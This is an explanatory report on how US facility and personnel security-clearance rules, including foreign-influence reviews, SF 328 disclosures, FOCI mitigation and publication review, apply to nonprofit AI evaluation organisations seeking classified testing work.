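A non-citizen researcher can sometimes see classified information under a limited access authorization. DCSA may grant one if the researcher has unique or unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract, and no suitable US citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request.

An authorization covers information up to Secret, but it does not cover:

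- Restricted Data, or Formerly Restricted Data, which mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as material about government encryption
- NATO information, with a narrow exception for citizens of member countries
- information that another government supplied in confidence
- anything that a US disclosure official has not approved for release to the researcher's country, or that the government has barred from foreign disclosure

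These limits rule out much of the classified work an AI evaluator would want to do, including cyber tests based on intelligence reports and most tests involving nuclear weapon design. But an Australian engineer might be able to help test a model on Secret information about flaws in a military computer system, if the government had approved that information for release to Australia.

The skills requirement is also hard to meet. An agency could probably find a US citizen to run an ordinary model evaluation, even if the non-citizen was better at it. The case would be stronger for a researcher who invented the method the contract requires and is one of the few people who can use it.

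Non-citizens cannot get temporary access while they wait for a decision. If a researcher with an authorization later becomes a citizen, the employer must report the naturalization. The researcher can then apply for an ordinary clearance, which doesn't carry the special limits on non-citizens.

### How clearance decisions weigh foreign ties

US citizenship makes a person eligible to apply for a clearance, but the government still examines the applicant's foreign ties. Since June 2017 all federal agencies have used the same guidelines, known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints them. Three of the thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States (Guideline A), foreign influence (Guideline B) and foreign preference (Guideline C).

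Adjudicators, the officials who decide whether to grant a clearance, consider the applicant's whole history and judge each case separately. The guidelines forbid discrimination based on national origin, and according to Walsh and colleagues there is no country blacklist. But adjudicators consider whether a country is known to target Americans to obtain secrets, and they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Two applicants with the same kind of family tie can therefore get different results if their relatives live in different countries.

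An ordinary foreign background should not raise a concern under Guideline A, which covers conduct such as supporting espionage, terrorism or the violent overthrow of the government. An applicant who once belonged to a group with unlawful aims can offset the concern by showing that they were unaware of those aims and left after learning of them. Brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest can also be excusable.

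Guidelines B and C are more likely to affect an evaluator's staff.

| Foreign tie | What can raise a concern | What can offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Family, friends or colleagues | Contact that increases the risk of pressure or manipulation | A low-risk country or occupation, much stronger ties to the United States, or casual and infrequent contact |
| Property or business interests | Interests large enough to create a conflict or give someone leverage | A value too small, or an interest too routine, to influence the applicant |
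| Employment | Work for a foreign government, or service to foreign interests that conflicts with US security | Authorization under US law or approval from the agency |
| Second citizenship or passport | Hiding a foreign passport, failing to use a US passport at the US border, or putting another country first | Citizenship that came from birth or parentage, a low-risk country, or willingness to give up a citizenship that creates a conflict |

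A naturalized engineer who calls her retired parents in France every week would have a good chance of overcoming a concern about foreign influence, because the French government is unlikely to threaten them to get American secrets. She would have a much harder case if her brother worked for a Chinese military laboratory, even if they rarely spoke. It would help if she had lived in the United States for decades and had her home, spouse and children there.

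Property works in a similar way. A quarter share in a family cottage in Portugal would give the Portuguese government little power over someone with substantial savings in the United States. An apartment in Shanghai worth most of the applicant's wealth could create a serious problem, because the Chinese authorities might be able to seize it. The applicant could sell the apartment, but would still have to explain their ties to any close relatives living in China.

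Some agencies used to require clearance applicants to give up their foreign citizenship or surrender their foreign passports. ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) describes the change that allowed clearance holders throughout the government to keep their foreign passports and, with some limits, use them. Naturalized citizens now generally don't have to give up either one. Use of a foreign passport before naturalization should also count less against an applicant, since the guidelines treat the exercise of foreign citizenship rights before naturalization as a possible mitigating factor.

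*Pick a Side* (Pietrowicz, 2025) proposes stricter rules that would bar dual citizens from classified information. Pietrowicz, a State Department attorney, wrote it in a personal capacity for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration. If the government adopted the proposal, an evaluator whose only security officer was a dual citizen could be left with a required post unfilled.

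### What is known about applicants with foreign ties

Concerns about foreign influence can block an individual's clearance even without evidence of foreign preference. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, a February 2026 decision from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, administrative judge Foreman (2026) found no disqualifying condition under Guideline C (foreign preference), but found that the applicant had not overcome the concerns under Guideline B (foreign influence). An applicant who gives up a second passport may therefore still be denied a clearance because of foreign family or property.

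These disputes can also take a long time. Another administrative judge at the same office, Coacher (2022), denied a clearance because the applicant had not overcome concerns about foreign influence. The decision came in May 2022, about 19 months after the Defense Department sent the applicant its formal statement of reasons. An evaluator whose executive director faced a similar dispute could lose its classified contract before the judge decided.

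Both are hearing decisions, not appeals, and they do not show how often naturalized applicants succeed. Hearings involve only disputed cases, so counting their denials would make the process look harsher than it is. ClearanceJobs calls foreign influence a top reason for denial and warns that applicants from countries unfriendly to the United States may face long delays, but it does not give an approval rate for naturalized citizens.

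There appears to be no official approval rate for them either, and GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* found in December 2025 that most of the national clearance data it reviewed was not reliable enough for overseeing the process. An evaluator cannot use these figures to estimate a particular founder's chances. It would do better to have the founder review the guidelines with a clearance lawyer before the organization commits to a contract.

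An evaluator may also lose an interim facility clearance after starting work under it. If DCSA withdraws the executive director's temporary personnel clearance because of newly discovered foreign ties, the evaluator must remove the director from that post or lose its interim facility clearance too. The director cannot appeal the withdrawal of a temporary clearance, so the board should decide in advance who would take over.

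### Question 3: non-citizens on the board or in management

An organization answers questions about its leaders on the SF 328, separately from the leaders' individual clearance applications. Question 3 asks whether any foreign person, including a permanent resident or visa holder, sits on the governing body or holds a management position. On the Department of Defense's May 2025 version of the form, management positions include managers and board committee members as well as directors and senior executives. An evaluator whose board members are all US citizens might still have to answer "yes" because a permanent resident manages its biology team.

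The evaluator must give each foreign person's name, duties, citizenship, immigration status, and clearance or exclusion status. It must also describe any earlier professional, academic or family ties between that person and the evaluator's managers or owners. If a Canadian director once supervised the executive director's doctorate, the evaluator should say so, even if neither of them thinks of it as a foreign tie.

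Question 3 does not cover an engineer on a work visa who has no management role. But the instructions for question 5, on contracts and arrangements with foreign persons, mention visa sponsorship, so an evaluator that sponsors the engineer's visa would have to answer "yes."

### Question 8: directors who work with foreign institutes

Question 8 covers managers who hold positions with a foreign person or serve as a foreign person's consultants or representatives. It applies even if the manager is a US citizen or is unpaid. If an American director of an evaluator advises an AI institute in Singapore for free, the evaluator must answer "yes."

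The director must then complete a Statement of Full Disclosure of Foreign Affiliations, which is part of the form. The statement asks for:

- the institute's name, address and business, including any products or services with both military and commercial uses
- the director's ownership or affiliation, and the institute's relationship with the evaluator
- the director's titles and duties at both organizations
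- the percentage of time that the director spends on the institute's work, and the average number of visits each year
- whether the director has ever registered as an agent of a foreign government

An adviser who visits Singapore once a year and comments on two research papers should be able to describe the role in a few sentences. A director who spends a third of each month there designing tests for the institute would have much more to explain, and DCSA might ask whether the director could use the same test questions in both jobs.

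Taking part in a dialogue with Chinese researchers does not by itself require a "yes" to question 8. A director who attends a two-day AI safety meeting in Geneva ordinarily holds no position with the Chinese participants and does not represent them. The answer would change to "yes" if the director became a visiting fellow at a Chinese university or joined the steering committee of the Swiss foundation that ran the dialogue, because the foundation is also a foreign person.

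If the evaluator agreed to organize the dialogue with a Chinese university, it would still have to disclose the agreement under question 5. If the director applied for a clearance, the vetting questionnaire would ask about close or continuing contact with foreign nationals. Walsh and colleagues explain that common interests can be enough to create such a relationship. A director who exchanges drafts with the same Beijing researcher every month should probably list that person, but a brief conversation over lunch would be less likely to count.

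Guideline L, on outside activities, can also apply to a director who advises a foreign institute. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists volunteer work for a foreign organization as a possible concern. A security review can resolve the concern by finding no conflict, and the director can resolve it by ending the work after learning of one. The director does not have to resign from the institute before applying, but should tell the evaluator's security officer about the role.

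These duties continue after the evaluator gets its clearance. A new foreign advisory post could be a material change that requires an updated SF 328. Cleared directors must report foreign travel. The evaluator must report suspicious contacts, such as a dialogue participant who repeatedly asks a director about classified tests. The evaluator could ask its directors to tell the security officer before they accept a foreign post or invitation.

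### A board with one non-citizen and a permanent-resident executive director

A hypothetical nonprofit evaluator wants to do Secret work at a government site. Four of its five directors, including the chair, are US citizens, and the fifth is a Canadian living in Toronto. Its founder and executive director is a British citizen with a green card and is not on the board.

The evaluator must disclose both the Canadian director and the British executive director under question 3. The Canadian director is the easier case and could probably stay on the board with an exclusion, because the director has one vote in five and no special powers. Staying would be harder if a foreign foundation had appointed the director, because DCSA would also have to consider the foundation's power over the board.

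The main obstacle is the executive director, the evaluator's founder, who is not a US citizen. If the founder keeps ultimate authority over the evaluator, it will not have an eligible senior management official. Waiting for the founder to become a citizen would preserve the current leadership, but the founder would then need a clearance, which could take several more months. If the founder cannot apply for citizenship for another three years, the agency will probably find someone else to do the work.

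The board could appoint a US citizen as chief executive and make the founder head of research. The evaluator would have to pay another senior salary, and the new executive would need the power to overrule the founder on budgets, hiring and tests. Donors who gave because they trusted the founder might object. The founder would probably need an exclusion in the new role, so a cleared researcher would have to direct the classified tests.

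If the new chief executive did not already have a clearance, the evaluator could request the investigation before the executive started work, provided both sides had committed to the job in writing. The executive would have to start within 45 days of receiving the clearance.

Replacing the Canadian director with a US citizen would simplify the SF 328 but would not solve the problem with the executive director. Making the American chair a full-time employee with ultimate authority over the evaluator would help more, but the chair would then need a clearance, and the board would lose an independent supervisor. The other directors could choose a new chair to oversee the former one, but the founder would still have to give up control.

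A separate cleared unit might let the founder keep running the original nonprofit. The unit would need its own American leaders, and the nonprofit would have to pay for a second board, separate accounts and more security staff. DCSA might also require the parent nonprofit to hold a clearance, which would again prevent the founder from running it. If DCSA did not, the unit's board could exclude the parent from access to classified information, and the founder and other uncleared staff could not see the classified results.

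The evaluator might also qualify for a limited determination, because the United States has security agreements with Britain. The founder might then be able to stay in charge if the British government provided the necessary assurances. But the agency would have to show that it needed this particular evaluator, and the clearance would not cover the next contract. The Canadian director would need an exclusion, because the exception for key managers would cover British citizens only.

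For a single six-month contract, none of these changes is likely to be worthwhile. If the agency expects to need the evaluator for several years, appointing an American chief executive is probably the most dependable choice, provided the founder is willing to give up control. A separate unit makes more sense if most of the evaluator's work will remain unclassified and the founder's leadership is important to it.

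## Reducing foreign influence and keeping the clearance

An evaluator under FOCI can get a facility clearance if it changes its board, funding or operations enough to satisfy DCSA. The changes must keep unauthorized people away from classified information and prevent the foreign interest from harming the classified work. A nonprofit with foreign donors but no foreign parent should need only the measures for foreign control or influence in section 2004.34(f) of the eCFR, which are more flexible and usually cheaper than those for foreign ownership.

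### Ownership agreements without shares

The ownership measures let a foreign shareholder keep its investment while giving up some or all of its power over the company. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it may have a "member" that the bylaws allow to appoint directors. If a British charity is the sole member of an American evaluator, it can choose the evaluator's whole board, much as a parent company could. The table shows how each measure might work with a foreign member.

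| Measure | Position of the foreign owner | Use with a foreign member |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director | Rarely needed, since a member without appointment rights has little power |
| Security control agreement | Has a right to board representation but not control | A good fit for a charity that appoints one director in seven |
| Special security agreement | Effectively controls the organization | Possible if the charity agrees to appoint only a minority of the board |
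| Proxy agreement | Gives its voting rights to cleared US citizens | Possible if state law and the bylaws allow a member to hand over its votes |
| Voting trust | Transfers legal title to cleared US citizens | A poor fit, because there may be no title to transfer |

Proxy agreements and voting trusts also require the organization to be able to operate independently of the foreign owner, including financially. Many nonprofits would fail this condition. An evaluator that gets most of its budget from the British charity could not show financial independence, no matter who held the charity's votes.

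All of these measures except the board resolution are also burdensome to maintain. The NISPOM rule, in the eCFR, requires the board to have a permanent government security committee, which must meet with DCSA at least once a year. The committee's chair must agree to the choice of facility security officer. The evaluator generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent. New outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the United States and have had no earlier involvement with the evaluator or its foreign owner. According to Jones, DCSA's guidance applies the same test to their immediate families. AI evaluation is a small field, so these requirements would exclude many of the people who understand the work.

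Giving up its appointment right altogether may be simpler for the charity. A charity normally takes no profit from an American nonprofit, so it has less reason to keep its votes than a shareholder with an investment to protect. The evaluator could amend its bylaws so the board chooses its own successors. If the charity feared the new board would abandon the original mission, it could ask to keep a veto over mergers and dissolution. The rule allows a foreign owner to keep these vetoes even under a proxy agreement, so DCSA might accept them here.

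### Rewriting grants and replacing foreign income

For most donor-funded evaluators, the cheapest first step is to amend the grant agreement. An amendment can remove a foreign foundation's right to appoint a trustee, approve the test plan or block publication, and still let it receive annual reports and audit spending. The evaluator would pay some legal fees and might lose the grant if the foundation refused. The amendment would not reduce the foundation's influence if the executive director kept asking for its approval by telephone.

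A donor that decides each year whether to renew its grant has more power over an evaluator than one that has paid in advance and cannot demand a refund. If a British foundation replaced an annual grant of $800,000 with an unconditional three-year grant of $2.4 million, it would have less power over the evaluator. But its share of the evaluator's revenue, $20 million before the change, would rise from 4 percent to about 11 percent in the first year, because the evaluator would record the whole grant at once. The evaluator should explain the increase to DCSA rather than keep the annual grant just to report a lower percentage.

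Ending a grant removes more of the donor's power, but the evaluator loses the money. Ending the grant does not help much if everyone expects the donor to return after the clearance decision.

Diversifying income reduces the harm any one foreign donor could do by leaving, but it can take years, and new American donors may want influence of their own. Approving a reduced budget and setting aside a reserve is a faster way for an evaluator to show that it would survive without foreign money. However, the evaluator cannot spend the reserve on testing, and the reserve only postpones the problem if the evaluator cannot replace the lost income or cut its costs.

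### Directors, committees and resolutions

Changing the board helps when the concern is who makes decisions about classified work. The board can assign oversight of that work to independent directors, who would need clearances to read classified reports. Finding and clearing these directors takes time, and they would have little effect if the other directors could overrule them or cut the security budget.

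A security committee partly addresses this problem by taking decisions about classified work away from the full board. On a board of seven, for example, three cleared American directors might control the classified budget, staffing and test plan. The other four would have to accept that they could not supervise that work. One resignation could also leave a small committee without enough members to act.

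A special board resolution requires little more than a lawyer's time and a yearly certification. The board could name the foreign donors, certify that they will not have access to classified information, and bar their representatives from positions that could affect classified work. The regulations prescribe similar wording for foreign shareholders. The resolution would not be credible if one foreign donor provided most of the organization's funding, because that donor could influence the work without holding any position. Excluding an individual director from classified information requires a separate resolution.

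DCSA can add requirements to any of these measures. An evaluator with engineers on work visas might need a technology control plan, which can include special badges, escorts and a separate work area. One that shares email and cloud accounts with a sister organization in London might need an electronic communications plan to separate the two networks. If DCSA requires such a plan, the mitigation measure is not final until the agency approves the plan.

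### A separate cleared unit or affiliate

An evaluator can put its classified work in a separate internal unit or move it to a new organization. An internal unit has its own staff, workspace and computers, which helps keep foreign colleagues away from classified information. But the original nonprofit still holds the clearance, so DCSA would continue to review its directors and donors.

A separately incorporated affiliate can hold its own clearance and have its own board and funders. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018), DCSA may exclude the parent from classified information instead of clearing it if the subsidiary will perform all the classified work. The agency must still consider whether anything about the parent could create an unacceptable risk.

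That review limits how much control the parent can keep. If the parent appoints every director of the affiliate and pays all its bills, the parent's foreign donors may have indirect power over the affiliate. The affiliate would have a stronger case if the parent could not dismiss the affiliate's directors at will and if government contracts or American grants covered the affiliate's costs.

The affiliate needs its own sponsor and must meet all nine conditions for a clearance. If it employed a chief executive, a security officer and two engineers at $250,000 a year each, including benefits, its staff would cost $1 million a year, on top of computing, insurance and an audit. That could be reasonable for an evaluator with several classified contracts but not for one with a single $500,000 project.

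Ordinary cooperation between the two organizations can also make the arrangement fail. The parent's researchers might design a test but be unable to see its classified results, because both organizations need clearances to share classified information. If the two share an executive director, office and messaging system, DCSA may doubt that they are really separate.

### A package for the $20 million evaluator

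The evaluator in the earlier example has $20 million in revenue, of which $1.2 million came from a foreign individual, $800,000 from a British foundation and $1.1 million from a foreign government body. Suppose it has already appointed an American chief executive and wants to do Secret work at a government site. One of its five directors is a Canadian whom the British foundation chose. The grant also lets the foundation approve changes to the test plan.

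A sensible package would have five parts:

1. The British foundation gives up its board seat and its power over the test plan but continues to receive annual reports.
2. The government body's grant ends on its current expiry date, and the evaluator does not renew it.
3. The board approves a budget that would work without any foreign money and sets aside a reserve.
4. The American chair, another American director and the chief executive obtain clearances and form a security committee with its own budget.
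5. The board passes a special resolution covering the remaining foreign donors and, if DCSA agrees, excludes the Canadian director from classified information.

Once the foreign government grant ended, foreign income would fall from 15.5 percent of revenue to 10.6 percent. The individual's gift would still exceed the 5 percent reporting threshold. If both remaining foreign donors left, the evaluator's revenue would fall to $16.9 million, and a $2 million reserve would replace their gifts for a year.

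The largest cost is losing the $1.1 million grant. The evaluator could ask DCSA about keeping it if the government body belonged to a close ally and paid only for an unclassified project. Changing the British foundation's rights is more urgent, because those rights give the foundation a say in who governs the evaluator and what the evaluator tests.

If the foundation insisted on its board seat, the evaluator could propose something like a security control agreement. DCSA might accept it, but the evaluator would need to have a cleared outside director and meet with the agency every year. A separate affiliate would be worth considering if classified work became regular or if the foundation's role was too valuable to give up.

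The evaluator should make the easy changes before filing the SF 328 and tell DCSA what it changed. It should start on the rest without waiting for the clearance decision, because companies told MITRE of waits of 40 weeks or more.

### National interest determinations

An organization under FOCI may need another approval, called a national interest determination, before it can receive proscribed information, but only if it would operate under a special security agreement. This requirement could affect an evaluator with a controlling foreign member, but should never affect one whose only foreign ties are ordinary donations.

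For Top Secret and special access program information, DCSA can make the determination itself while it considers the facility clearance. Three other categories also require the agreement of the agency that controls them:

- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for sensitive compartmented information
- the Department of Energy for Restricted Data
- the NSA for communications security information

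After DCSA makes its determination, it asks the controlling agency to agree. That agency has 30 days to accept, refuse or ask for more information. If it asks for more, it must update DCSA in writing every 30 days until it decides, so the wait can be much longer than a month. Jones cites a 2020 government estimate of at least 60 days, with 30 for the first determination and 30 for the controlling agency.

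The evaluator can start using one category of information as soon as the responsible agency agrees, even if another agency is still deciding on a different category. If the Department of Energy refused access to Restricted Data, the evaluator could still receive intelligence information that the Director of National Intelligence had approved. DCSA would have to consider whether the reason for the refusal affected the rest of the clearance. Approval normally carries over to renewed contracts and new task orders on the same terms.

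Companies and law firms urged the government to abolish these determinations when it revised the rules in 2018. The Information Security Oversight Office kept them because some categories of information require their own assessment. It also refused to presume approval for organizations with good records, citing the risk to national security.

Congress later exempted some organizations with parents in allied countries from national interest determinations. *Removal of National Interest Determination Requirements for Certain Entities*, on the federal contracting website Wifcon, reproduces section 842 of the 2019 defense authorization act. Under that section, a "covered NTIB entity" operating under a special security agreement has not needed a determination since October 1, 2020. NTIB stands for the national technology and industrial base, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section limits to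 activities in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

According to Jones, the exemption covers an American subsidiary only if its ultimate parent and every parent in between are in these countries. An evaluator controlled by a London charity might qualify, but not if a Swiss foundation controlled the charity. Jones does not list New Zealand, but Congress added it in the 2023 defense authorization act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An evaluator with a parent there should ask DCSA to confirm that the exemption applies, as should any nonprofit whose foreign parent is a member rather than a shareholder. An exempt subsidiary still needs the special security agreement.

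The U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government* also bars the Defense and Energy Departments from awarding such entities contracts that require proscribed information, unless the department's secretary grants a waiver. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's directive, an otherwise eligible entity does not need a waiver if it agrees to a proxy agreement or voting trust. The restriction would apply to an evaluator controlled by another country's public AI institute, even if that country was a close ally.

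### Reporting new grants, directors and travel

A cleared evaluator must report material changes to its foreign ties on an updated SF 328, but it need not repeat answers that have not changed. The NISPOM rule does not define "material" for this purpose. The evaluator should report a new foreign grant that changes an answer on the form or gives the donor a right of approval. It probably need not report another $5,000 from a foundation already on the form, but it should agree with DCSA on how to handle small gifts.

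Some reports are due before anyone signs an agreement. If a British evaluation group offers to merge with the American nonprofit and choose its board, the nonprofit must notify DCSA when negotiations begin, and the notice must include a plan for dealing with the foreign control.

When the evaluator reports a new director among its key management personnel, it must include the person's citizenship, date of birth, and place of birth. The evaluator would be wise to collect this information before the board votes.

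An evaluator working as a subcontractor has to tell its prime contractor when it reports changes like these to DCSA. If the prime contractor is an AI developer, the developer will learn that something about the evaluator has changed. The rule requires only notice that the evaluator made a report, so the evaluator could ask DCSA whether it may leave the donor's name out of the notice.

Cleared employees must report foreign travel, including personal trips. This requirement took effect by August 2022 for organizations that DCSA oversees. Researchers who often attend conferences abroad will need a simple way to send their travel plans to the security officer.

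### Yearly certifications and government reviews

Every cleared organization must inspect its own security program at least once a year. The senior management official then certifies in writing that the inspection took place, that the organization corrected any problems, and that the other key managers know the results.

If the evaluator has a mitigation measure, its board and key managers must also certify each year that they are complying with it and submit a report. The $20 million evaluator might confirm in its report that the British foundation had not tried to influence the test plan, and describe any changes in the security committee.

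DCSA normally reviews cleared organizations every 12 or 18 months, according to GAO. Jones reports that DCSA uses the 12-month schedule for organizations with FOCI measures. Many organizations wait longer, since GAO found in April 2026 that DCSA conducts less than 40 percent of its required inspections. An evaluator could go several years without an outside check, so its board should not assume the program is sound just because DCSA has not raised a problem. An independent security specialist could review the program between DCSA inspections.

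### How an organization can lose its clearance

DCSA can invalidate, revoke or terminate a facility clearance. Invalidation temporarily bars the evaluator from bidding on or receiving new classified contracts, but it can continue existing ones if the contracting agency agrees. Jones, citing GAO, adds that the evaluator cannot receive new classified material, which could stop a testing project that depends on regular threat reports.

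Revocation ends the clearance because the organization cannot or will not protect classified information or follow the security rules. Termination also ends it, but only because the organization no longer needs access. In both cases, the organization must return its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs.

Suppose a cleared evaluator accepts a foreign grant that gives the donor a veto over its budget, and DCSA decides that the evaluator is now under FOCI. If the evaluator negotiates in good faith and no classified information is at risk, DCSA may leave the clearance in place while the two work out a solution. DCSA must invalidate the clearance if the evaluator refuses to negotiate or cannot carry out an acceptable measure. If no measure could remove the danger, DCSA must revoke the clearance.

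The evaluator could avoid this by making large foreign grants conditional on DCSA's response. The grant agreement could delay the donor's rights until the agency has reviewed them, and could let the evaluator return the money without penalty if the agency objects. A donor may dislike the delay, but losing a classified contract halfway through would be more disruptive.

### Government review before publication

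A cleared evaluator needs the contracting agency's permission to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract. In its request, the evaluator must say roughly when and where the information will appear. Permission for one report does not cover later findings, and declassified information still needs approval before release. During security reviews, DCSA checks that the agency approved what the evaluator published.

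Unless the agency forbids it, the evaluator may disclose some basic facts without asking:

- that it has the contract, and the subject in general terms if that is unclassified
- the type of contract
- the total value, unless this would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area
- whether the contract will lead to hiring or job losses

An evaluator could therefore normally announce a $2 million contract to test models' cyber skills, but it would need permission to publish the models' scores or explain how it tested them, even if that information were unclassified. The rule sets no deadline for the agency to answer, and a slow review could make the results useless to anyone deciding whether to use a new model.

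The best time to deal with this is before signing the contract. The agency can authorize particular disclosures in advance in its written security instructions. The evaluator could ask for permission to publish its general methods, a 30-day limit on reviews, and written reasons for any deletion. It should also list its existing unclassified projects, so that the agency cannot later treat them as part of the classified contract.

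### The effect on an evaluator's independence

Critics could reasonably object that these rules weaken the independence that makes an outside evaluator useful. The government may want to buy the model under test, or may already have praised it publicly. If the government can also approve the evaluator's directors and delay its reports, readers have less reason to trust the findings.

The concern about directors is strongest for an evaluator with a foreign parent. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the government approves the people who take over the parent's votes. An evaluator that only has foreign donors can usually choose its own directors. The government can still block the appointment of a chief executive or security committee member by refusing that person a clearance, but it can't name a replacement.

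Using a separate affiliate addresses much of this objection. The original nonprofit keeps its own board, and the affiliate's contract does not give the agency control over tests that the nonprofit runs independently. If the nonprofit tests a public model with its own questions and money, it can publish the results without the agency's permission.

The separation works less well if the same people do both jobs. An engineer who has seen a classified test cannot forget it when designing a public one, and may avoid a promising question because it resembles a classified one. The engineer's nondisclosure agreement also applies at both organizations. The nonprofit cannot check the affiliate's classified results, so it should not present them to the public as its own findings.

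An evaluator known mainly for its public reports should therefore use a separate affiliate if it expects regular classified work, and should give the two organizations different researchers and mostly different directors. For a single small contract, an affiliate would cost too much, and the evaluator would do better to spend its time negotiating clear publication terms. In either case, it should state in each public report whether a government agency reviewed the text and whether it removed anything, if the agency allows that disclosure.

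## Access for an evaluator that has no clearance of its own

An evaluator that cannot meet these conditions, or does not want to, may still be able to contribute to classified testing. An agency can give one of the evaluator's researchers access directly, or a cleared organization can hire the researcher. DCSA can sometimes approve the evaluator for a single contract. The evaluator can also write an unclassified test and leave the classified part to government staff. Nobody at the evaluator needs a clearance in that case.

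### Direct access for a named individual

Section 117.2(b)(1) of the NISPOM rule, in the eCFR, leaves agencies free to give classified information under their control to "any individual designated by them." The agency acts under separate executive orders or the Atomic Energy Act, so DCSA does not review the person's employer. A researcher from an evaluator that gets 60 percent of its budget from a Swiss foundation could therefore advise the NSA on classified tests, even if DCSA would find the evaluator to be under FOCI.

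The researcher must still be found personally eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information. The agency will examine the researcher's foreign ties, which might include a salary that depends on the Swiss foundation. It can move quickly if the researcher already has a clearance, but investigating someone without one can take months.

One way to arrange this is for the agency to appoint the researcher as a temporary government employee. Federal law has a category for part-time advisers, called special government employees, whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. Under such an appointment, a researcher could work two days a week at the agency and three at the evaluator.

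For full-time work, the agency might borrow the researcher under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more, and the researcher can remain an employee of the evaluator throughout. The agency and the evaluator negotiate who pays the salary. Universities and FFRDCs can take part, but other nonprofits must show that one of their main functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An evaluator that works mostly for AI developers could have trouble meeting this test.

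An agency can also hire the researcher as a consultant. Section 117.10 places an agency's own consultants outside the industrial security program, and the agency decides on their access under its own procedures. The contract should be with the researcher personally. If the agency contracts with the evaluator instead, and the evaluator's staff need classified information for the work, the evaluator needs a facility clearance.

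Conflict-of-interest law bars appointees and borrowed employees from taking part in government decisions that would affect their outside employer's finances. A researcher borrowed from the evaluator, for example, could not help an agency decide whether to fund it.

### Who controls the findings

A report that a researcher writes as a government employee belongs to the government. The agency decides whether to publish it, and the evaluator has no right to a copy. A consultant might negotiate more freedom to publish unclassified work, but the agency would still control anything classified.

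The nondisclosure agreement still applies after the researcher returns to the evaluator. Federal law also forbids government employees from revealing trade secrets they learn on the job, which could include much of what a tester learns about an unreleased model. The researcher would return better informed, but the evaluator could not publish the findings as its own.

Even unclassified findings may stay private. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked two White House officials to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible." ABC News reported that the center was still not publishing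 in November.

Appointments can also end abruptly. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days. Burns held the center's top job, so the episode is weak evidence of the risk to a technical adviser. It is still a good reason for an evaluator to keep a researcher's old job open during an assignment.

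Before the assignment starts, the evaluator and the agency should agree in writing which projects the researcher must avoid and which subjects the researcher may publish on afterward. The evaluator should also plan for the possibility that the researcher will have to stay out of some of its tests after returning.

### Working under a cleared organization

A cleared university, FFRDC or company can hire an evaluator's researcher and request a personnel clearance so the researcher can work on its classified contract. The researcher might resign from the evaluator, take unpaid leave or work part-time for both. DCSA would review the new employer's foreign ties but not the evaluator's, although any continuing job at the evaluator could come up in the researcher's own clearance review.

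A US citizen may be able to start on temporary eligibility, which normally lasts no more than a year, while the government completes its investigation. A temporary Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, so it would be of little use for testing a model on nuclear weapon design. A non-citizen would need a limited access authorization. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the government cancels an authorization when the project it covers ends, so the host would have to request another one for its next project.

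The host can also take on the researcher as a consultant. The NISPOM rule defines a consultant as an individual who is under contract to a cleared organization and is paid directly by it. For security purposes, the host treats the consultant as its own employee. The consultant may see classified information only on the host's premises or during authorized classified visits, so could not take a classified test back to the evaluator's office.

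The host must pay the researcher directly, so the evaluator earns nothing from the arrangement. The host also receives the work and would have to ask the contracting agency before publishing anything from it. It could decline to ask if it found the results embarrassing or had other priorities.

### Why a subcontractor needs its own clearance

If an evaluator signs the contract itself, receives the payment and sends three engineers to work at the host's site, it is a subcontractor. Under section 117.17, a subcontractor whose work requires classified information must have its own facility clearance, even if all the material stays with the host. The host cannot request clearances for the engineers instead, because section 117.10 bars a contractor from submitting requests for a subcontractor's employees.

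The requirement makes sense because the evaluator would still be the engineers' employer. It could assign their work, promote them or dismiss them, and a foreign donor with power over the evaluator could influence those decisions. The government learns nothing about that donor from the host's clearance.

The rules are less clear when a consultant works through a one-person company. Tully Legal's *Will DCSA Interpret the Newly Codified NISPOM* raises the question of whether a contract in the company's name still qualifies, since the definition of a consultant refers to an individual. The law firm criticizes DCSA for treating some small businesses as though they were improperly holding clearances for subcontractors' staff. DCSA also decides when a self-employed consultant needs an organizational clearance. A researcher can avoid much of this uncertainty by signing the contract personally. An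 evaluator with forty employees could not plausibly call itself a consultant.

An uncleared evaluator also could not win a classified testing contract and pass the classified part to a university, because Section 117.9 requires a prime contractor to hold a facility clearance even if only its subcontractors will see classified information. The agency could instead give the university a classified contract and the evaluator a separate unclassified one.

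### Limited eligibility for one contract

An evaluator that wants access as an organization for a single project can ask an agency about a limited eligibility determination. The ordinary kind, in section 117.9(m) of the eCFR, is for organizations whose access the government limits for reasons other than foreign influence. It covers only the requesting agency's information, for one narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance.

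The agency must submit the request itself, show a compelling need, explain why the access should be limited and formally accept the risk associated with that rationale. A cleared company ordinarily cannot make the request. However, an organization that already has this kind of eligibility and is not under FOCI can sponsor a sub-entity, such as a subsidiary, for the same contract.

This would do little for most evaluators that have failed to get a full clearance, because they must still meet the other conditions, including the one on cleared officials. Section 117.7 of the eCFR refers to both kinds of limited determination as possible exceptions to its citizenship requirement, but section 117.9(m) does not explain how the ordinary kind would relax it. A non-citizen executive director should therefore not rely on that exception.

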